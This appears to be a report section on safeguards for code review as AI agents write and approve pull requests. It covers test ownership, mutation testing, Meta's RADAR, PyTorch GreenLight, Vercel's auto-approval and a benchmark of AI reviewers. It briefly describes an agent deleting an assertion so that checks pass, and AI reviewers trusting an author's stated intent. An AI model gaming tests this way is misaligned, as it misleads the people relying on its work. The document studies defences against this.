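Most of the developers interviewed or surveyed preferred to start with production code, which they considered more critical. Poor test code and a lack of tool support also discouraged them from starting with tests. Tools could help by listing test files first, since reviewers comment more on files near the top.

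### Requiring a person to review test changes

GitHub lets a project name owners for particular files and block a merge until an owner approves. A team could apply this to its test folders, so that nobody could delete an assertion to make the checks pass unless a colleague approved.

Companies that automate approval treat tests inconsistently. Vercel, a web-hosting company, requires human approval for files with named owners but otherwise classes test changes as low-risk, so an agent can approve them, according to its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta bars some automated tasks with "test" in their names from merging without human review, yet its AI reviewer treats added tests as a sign of safety. An added test rarely breaks anything immediately, but it may check nothing.

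Requiring human approval doesn't ensure that reviewers read the change carefully. When Vercel required it for every change, 52% of approvals came without a comment. A narrower rule would take less time and might get more attention from reviewers. It could cover only changes that edit or delete existing tests, because those can remove a check that someone else wrote.

### Showing what the tests did not cover

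A coverage report, the usual way to show gaps in tests, would not reveal the shop's mistake. The tests for 60 and 40 euros run every line of a simple fee function, so coverage is 100%.

Mutation testing can show the reviewer what the tests fail to check. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing "more than 50" with "50 or more", and runs the tests again. If they still pass, they don't distinguish between the two versions. Both of the shop's tests would still pass after this change, and the tool could report that on the exact line that contains the fault.

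Mutation testing inserts small artificial faults into code to check whether the tests catch them, and Google shows developers undetected faults during code review. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues analysed almost 15 million artificial faults in *Does Mutation Testing Improve Testing Practices?* (2021). Developers who used mutation testing wrote more tests, and fewer artificial faults went undetected over time. The study also found evidence that mutation testing would have pointed to gaps in the tests when developers introduced serious past bugs. This is good evidence that the method improves tests, but the study didn't measure how carefully reviewers read the code.

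Mutation testing finds missing tests more readily than wrong ones. The agent in the previous section wrote a test that requires a 5-euro fee at exactly 50 euros. That test fails when the tool changes the comparison, so the tool reports no gap, and the reviewer sees a second passing result based on the same misreading. The method also takes computing time, and some artificial changes don't affect what the program does, so developers can waste effort on gaps that don't exist.

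### Tests that fail without the change

A team can also run the new tests on the old code. A test that fails there and passes on the new version shows that the change did something the test can detect. Suppose the shop used to charge 5 euros on every order:

| Test | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| A 60-euro order must be free | Fails | Passes |
| A 40-euro order must cost 5 euros | Passes | Passes |
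| A 60-euro order, with the assertion missing | Passes | Passes |
| The agent's test that a 50-euro order must cost 5 euros | Passes | Passes |

The first test is evidence that the new rule works for at least one order. The other three pass both times, but one is a useful guard on existing behaviour, one checks nothing and one is wrong. A list of tests that passed both times would therefore give the reviewer a short set to read closely. A reviewer who sees the 50-euro test on the list might ask why the new rule makes no difference at the amount specified in the rule.

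A test can fail on the old code and still be inadequate, as the incomplete test for the Django bug showed. A new test may also fail only because it calls a function that the old code doesn't have. If a change is meant to restructure code without altering its behaviour, none of its tests should fail before the change.

The same comparison can be reversed to show that a contribution breaks something. PyTorch is a widely used machine-learning framework with close ties to Meta. Its playbook for AI coding (PyTorch, 2026) describes a plan to have an agent write a small test whenever a contribution breaks something inside Meta. The test must pass without the contribution and fail with it. Outside contributors would then get a concrete example of the fault, and the project would gain a test for it.

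### Judging before the result appears

If a passing check makes reviewers search less, a review tool could hide the result until they have recorded a first verdict. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a similar idea with 199 people who made decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

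People who rely less on a tool don't always rely on it more appropriately. In *Who Goes First?*, a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but found the advice less useful.

Neither experiment involved code. Stubbornness would probably do less damage in code review, because a reviewer who disagrees with a failing required check still can't merge the change. The larger problem is that reviewers spend time reading code the author is about to fix. And if a team sends out only passing changes, reviewers know the check passed even when the mark is hidden.

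A reviewer who already knows that the checks passed could still read the issue and list the cases the tests should include before opening them. For the shop, an obvious case would be "exactly 50 euros", listed with the fee the customer should pay. This takes a minute or two and would expose both the developer's missing test and the agent's wrong one, though it needs a trial on real reviews.

### Holding reviewers responsible

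Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who ran the flight-simulator experiment described earlier, also made some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). These students made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not accountable.

Accountability had a less clear effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, a 1998 experiment with 25 airline pilots, making them accountable had no reliable effect. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people, in which case a manager couldn't produce the same result by announcing a rule. These experiments didn't involve code either.

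Blaming reviewers for every defect they miss would make them object to harmless changes more often, and they might refuse to review difficult ones. Some defects also take months to appear, and by then nobody remembers what the reviewer could reasonably have noticed.

A company can instead monitor how people review. *Meta's surprising key to faster code reviews* reports that when Meta tried to speed up its reviews, it also tracked how long reviewers looked at each change, to guard against cursory approval. Viewing time is a closer measure of scrutiny than a comment count, although a reviewer who knows about the measure can leave a window open without reading the code. The software company Intercom holds the engineer who ships a change responsible for it. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, that engineer must watch the change go live and be ready to undo it, even if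 an AI approved it. This makes it clear who has to act when something breaks, but the same engineer is also the person most likely to share any misunderstanding behind the code.

### Should people still read the code?

Most of these remedies depend on a person reading the change, but some practitioners think people should stop doing so. In early 2026, the security software company StrongDM described a "software factory" in which people neither write nor review code. Instead, they write scenarios that describe how the product should behave, hide them from the coding agents, and judge the software by how well it satisfies them. This addresses the independence problem, because an agent that misreads the shop's rule can't write the same misreading into a scenario it never sees. But somebody still has to think of including the 50-euro order in the scenarios.

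Vercel makes the narrower argument that most changes in a mature codebase require only verifying that the code works, which AI can do, and not agreeing on what to build. People would then concentrate on design and on the changes that automation flags.

Others think reading code has become more important. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, argues that agents have made writing code fast while people read no faster, so the hard part is now being confident that a change is right. He cites figures from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, showing 31.3% more pull requests merged without any review as teams moved from low to high AI use. He thinks this happened because reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone chose it. He still thinks a prototype with no users needs much less review than a system that handles people's money.

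Lamb (2026) is a maintainer of DataFusion, an open-source query engine that had 500 open pull requests by mid-October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, he writes that he still sees a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom and leaves the cause. He knows of no valuable production system that agents have built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review.

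Only part of Lamb's complaint requires reading code. A maintainer can often tell from the title of a request that it addresses a problem nobody has, but usually has to follow the code to tell a symptom from a cause or to notice that the shop already has a promotions module.

Review is also a way for teammates to build a shared understanding over time, as PyTorch maintainer ezyang (2026) describes it in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, and better evidence wouldn't serve that purpose. He is less sure that this effort makes sense for strangers who contribute only once.

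A project can hold both views. PyTorch expects people to read every line of AI-generated code that they would otherwise have written by hand, and it keeps unreviewed AI code out of its main repository. It allows such code in separate, experimental repositories if a named person owns it and has reviewed its design. That code should sit behind an interface designed by people, so that someone could discard and rewrite it. PyTorch would consider accepting unreviewed code into the main repository if it came with a reviewed program that verifies its output. How much people must read therefore depends on how well other safeguards can contain or catch mistakes.

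### How Meta and PyTorch sort changes by risk

Meta (2022) once said that every change must be reviewed, "without exception". It has since built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which lets some changes through without a person. Adams and colleagues explain why: in a year, the lines of code in a typical human-merged change roughly doubled and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. A falling share got a review within 24 hours. RADAR works as follows:

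1. It identifies who or what made the change. For a fixed, mechanical edit, such as renaming a function everywhere, people approve the procedure once and the resulting changes skip the next steps. An AI agent working from a standard set of instructions qualifies only if those instructions have a clean record over 60 days, with no production incidents and few reversals or human rejections.
2. Fixed rules exclude sensitive work, including open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting law. For changes written by people, the CI results must also be acceptable.
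3. A machine-learning model scores the risk that the change will cause a production incident. By default, a person's change must be among the safest 5%. The limit is 20% for most AI sources and 50% for those with a strong safety record.
4. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security weakness or a large structural change disqualifies it.
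5. An automated change that passes every step merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can merge at once and have a colleague review the change afterwards, or skip that review if the change meets stricter criteria.
6. Everything else goes to a human reviewer.

A passing CI result is only one of several conditions, and the AI reviewer is supposed to refuse business logic that needs human judgement. The shop's delivery rule should therefore fail the AI review even if all its tests pass.

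RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues reported their results. The changes it reviewed were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Their median time in review was 35% lower than that of changes reviewed by people. Adams and colleagues also report a cut of "over 330%" in the time to close a change, which can't be literally true because a duration can't fall by more than 100%.

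The safety figures mostly reflect which changes Meta chose for automated review. The paper gives an example in which Meta's risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then have six times the average incident rate, and the rest would have 0.44 times the average. Unflagged changes would therefore cause incidents about one fourteenth as often as flagged ones, even if people reviewed both groups in the same way. RADAR adds further filters, so a ratio of one fiftieth needn't mean that automated review is safer than human review of the same changes.

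Adams and colleagues say their comparison isn't causal. They also report that safety didn't suffer when Meta relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, but they published only combined rates for the whole period, so readers can't compare the two settings. A footnote appears to say that experts examined the incidents and thought a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, human review might have added little for these changes, though such judgements are hard to make after the fact.

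PyTorch has adapted RADAR for open source under the name GreenLight. Under the plan PyTorch set out in May 2026, the system assesses a pull request's risk, reviews it and approves it if it meets the criteria, while other requests still need a human reviewer. It applies only to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files concerned. PyTorch's stated aim is to remove delay from easy reviews without lowering the standard for merging. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that by November PyTorch was letting the AI reviewer approve its maintainers' requests. PyTorch gave no error rates in the May plan, writing only that RADAR's approvals inside Meta "are good". Meta's results may not carry over to other projects, because Meta has a single large codebase, its own risk model and extensive automated testing.

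Machine approval is spreading quickly. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) reports that Copilot gained the ability to approve pull requests in September 2026. At Intercom, AI alone approves 19.2% of pull requests. In *Claude Approvals*, Mawer (2026) argues that a risk classifier should be allowed to add reviewers but never remove them. He also notes that the starter policy for Anthropic's approval agent leaves the files that steer coding agents unguarded. A change to one of those files can look harmless and still affect everything the agents write afterwards.

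### How many bugs do machine reviewers find?

The case for automatic approval depends partly on what the AI reviewer misses. The October 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues gives the best current figures. Each of its 1,000 open-source tasks contains a bug. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the merge, and people discovered the rest only afterwards. The agents didn't know there was a bug to find.

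The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the first kind within its top five comments and 64.2% of the second, the bugs that had escaped the original review. It cost about $3 per change. On 800 tasks from one company's private code, the agents' results were up to 25.5% lower, partly because fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines.

The benchmark also puts people at 50% and people plus the best agent at 82.1%. Both numbers depend on how the researchers chose the bugs, so neither is an estimate of how many bugs a typical reviewer finds. People had caught half of the chosen bugs, and the agent found 64.2% of the other half.

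Agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that required knowledge of other parts of the project. Human reviewers were better than agents at noticing maintainability problems but worse at finding severe bugs. This suits a team that wants people to look after design, but it weakens the case for letting agents approve a long series of small changes, which can gradually make the code harder to follow.

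Some agents also relied too much on what the author said the code did. In one task from Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the code was supposed to do. Agents ran code in only about 8% of their steps, so they mostly judged changes by reading.

The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Every task contained a known bug, and the best agent made about six comments per change, so a team would still need to measure how many warnings the agent gives on sound code. Models have improved since the July 2026 versions tested. Yang and colleagues concluded that their evidence supported skipping human review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm.

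### Is it safer to remove review openly?

Approving a change without reading it can be worse than having no review, because the author and everyone who later relies on the approval may think somebody read the code. If a team openly drops the review requirement, the author at least knows that nobody else will look.

Vercel is the closest comparison. When it required review, people approved 18% of pull requests in its largest codebase in less than five minutes. The company built an AI classifier to label each change high or low risk, tested it silently at first, and set limits on reversals beyond which it would end the experiment. It then let the AI approve low-risk changes, though authors could still ask for a human review.

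None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review were reversed, compared with two of the 513 that people reviewed. This fits Vercel's claim that skipping review did no measurable harm, but two reversals are too few to show much. If those two had been distributed at random among all 1,184 changes, both would have been in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Vercel's upper estimate of the reversal rate without review is 0.6%, higher than the 0.4% observed with review. Authors may also have asked for review when they were unsure of a change, and counting reversals misses bugs that someone later fixes without reversing the change.

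Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and they reached large, high-risk changes in 9 hours instead of 24.7. Among the remaining reviews, the share of high-risk ones that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Some of that rise may come from the agent's warning on each high-risk change, which described what to worry about. The share of high-risk changes that were rubber-stamped barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%. A person also reviewed and approved the one change that caused an incident, after the classifier had correctly marked it high-risk.

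Whether it helps to drop human review of low-risk changes depends on how reviewers use the saved time. Suppose 1,000 low-risk changes contain 10 defects, and reviewers find one of them by spending three minutes on each change. Dropping those reviews saves 50 hours. If the reviewers spend that time on 200 risky changes containing 40 defects, and their detection rate rises from 50% to 60%, they find four more defects and miss the one they would have found. If they use the time to write more code instead, they still miss that defect and find no additional ones.

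A "low risk" label can also be wrong. Vercel's classifier marks 92% of security changes as high-risk, so the other 8% could merge without human review, though some of those may be harmless. People may come to trust the label as readily as a passing check. At Vercel, 43% of low-risk changes still got voluntary reviews, and 70% of those reviews contained no comments.

For small changes that are easy to reverse, openly dropping the review requirement is probably safer than keeping a review that nobody really does, provided that the team keeps checking that changes labelled low-risk really are. The team could send a random tenth of these changes to someone with enough time to read them properly. Reversals are so rare that an audit of 100 changes would usually include none, so the auditors should record every problem they would have wanted fixed, including weak tests and duplicated code. If they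 keep finding such problems, the team should tighten its criteria for low-risk changes.
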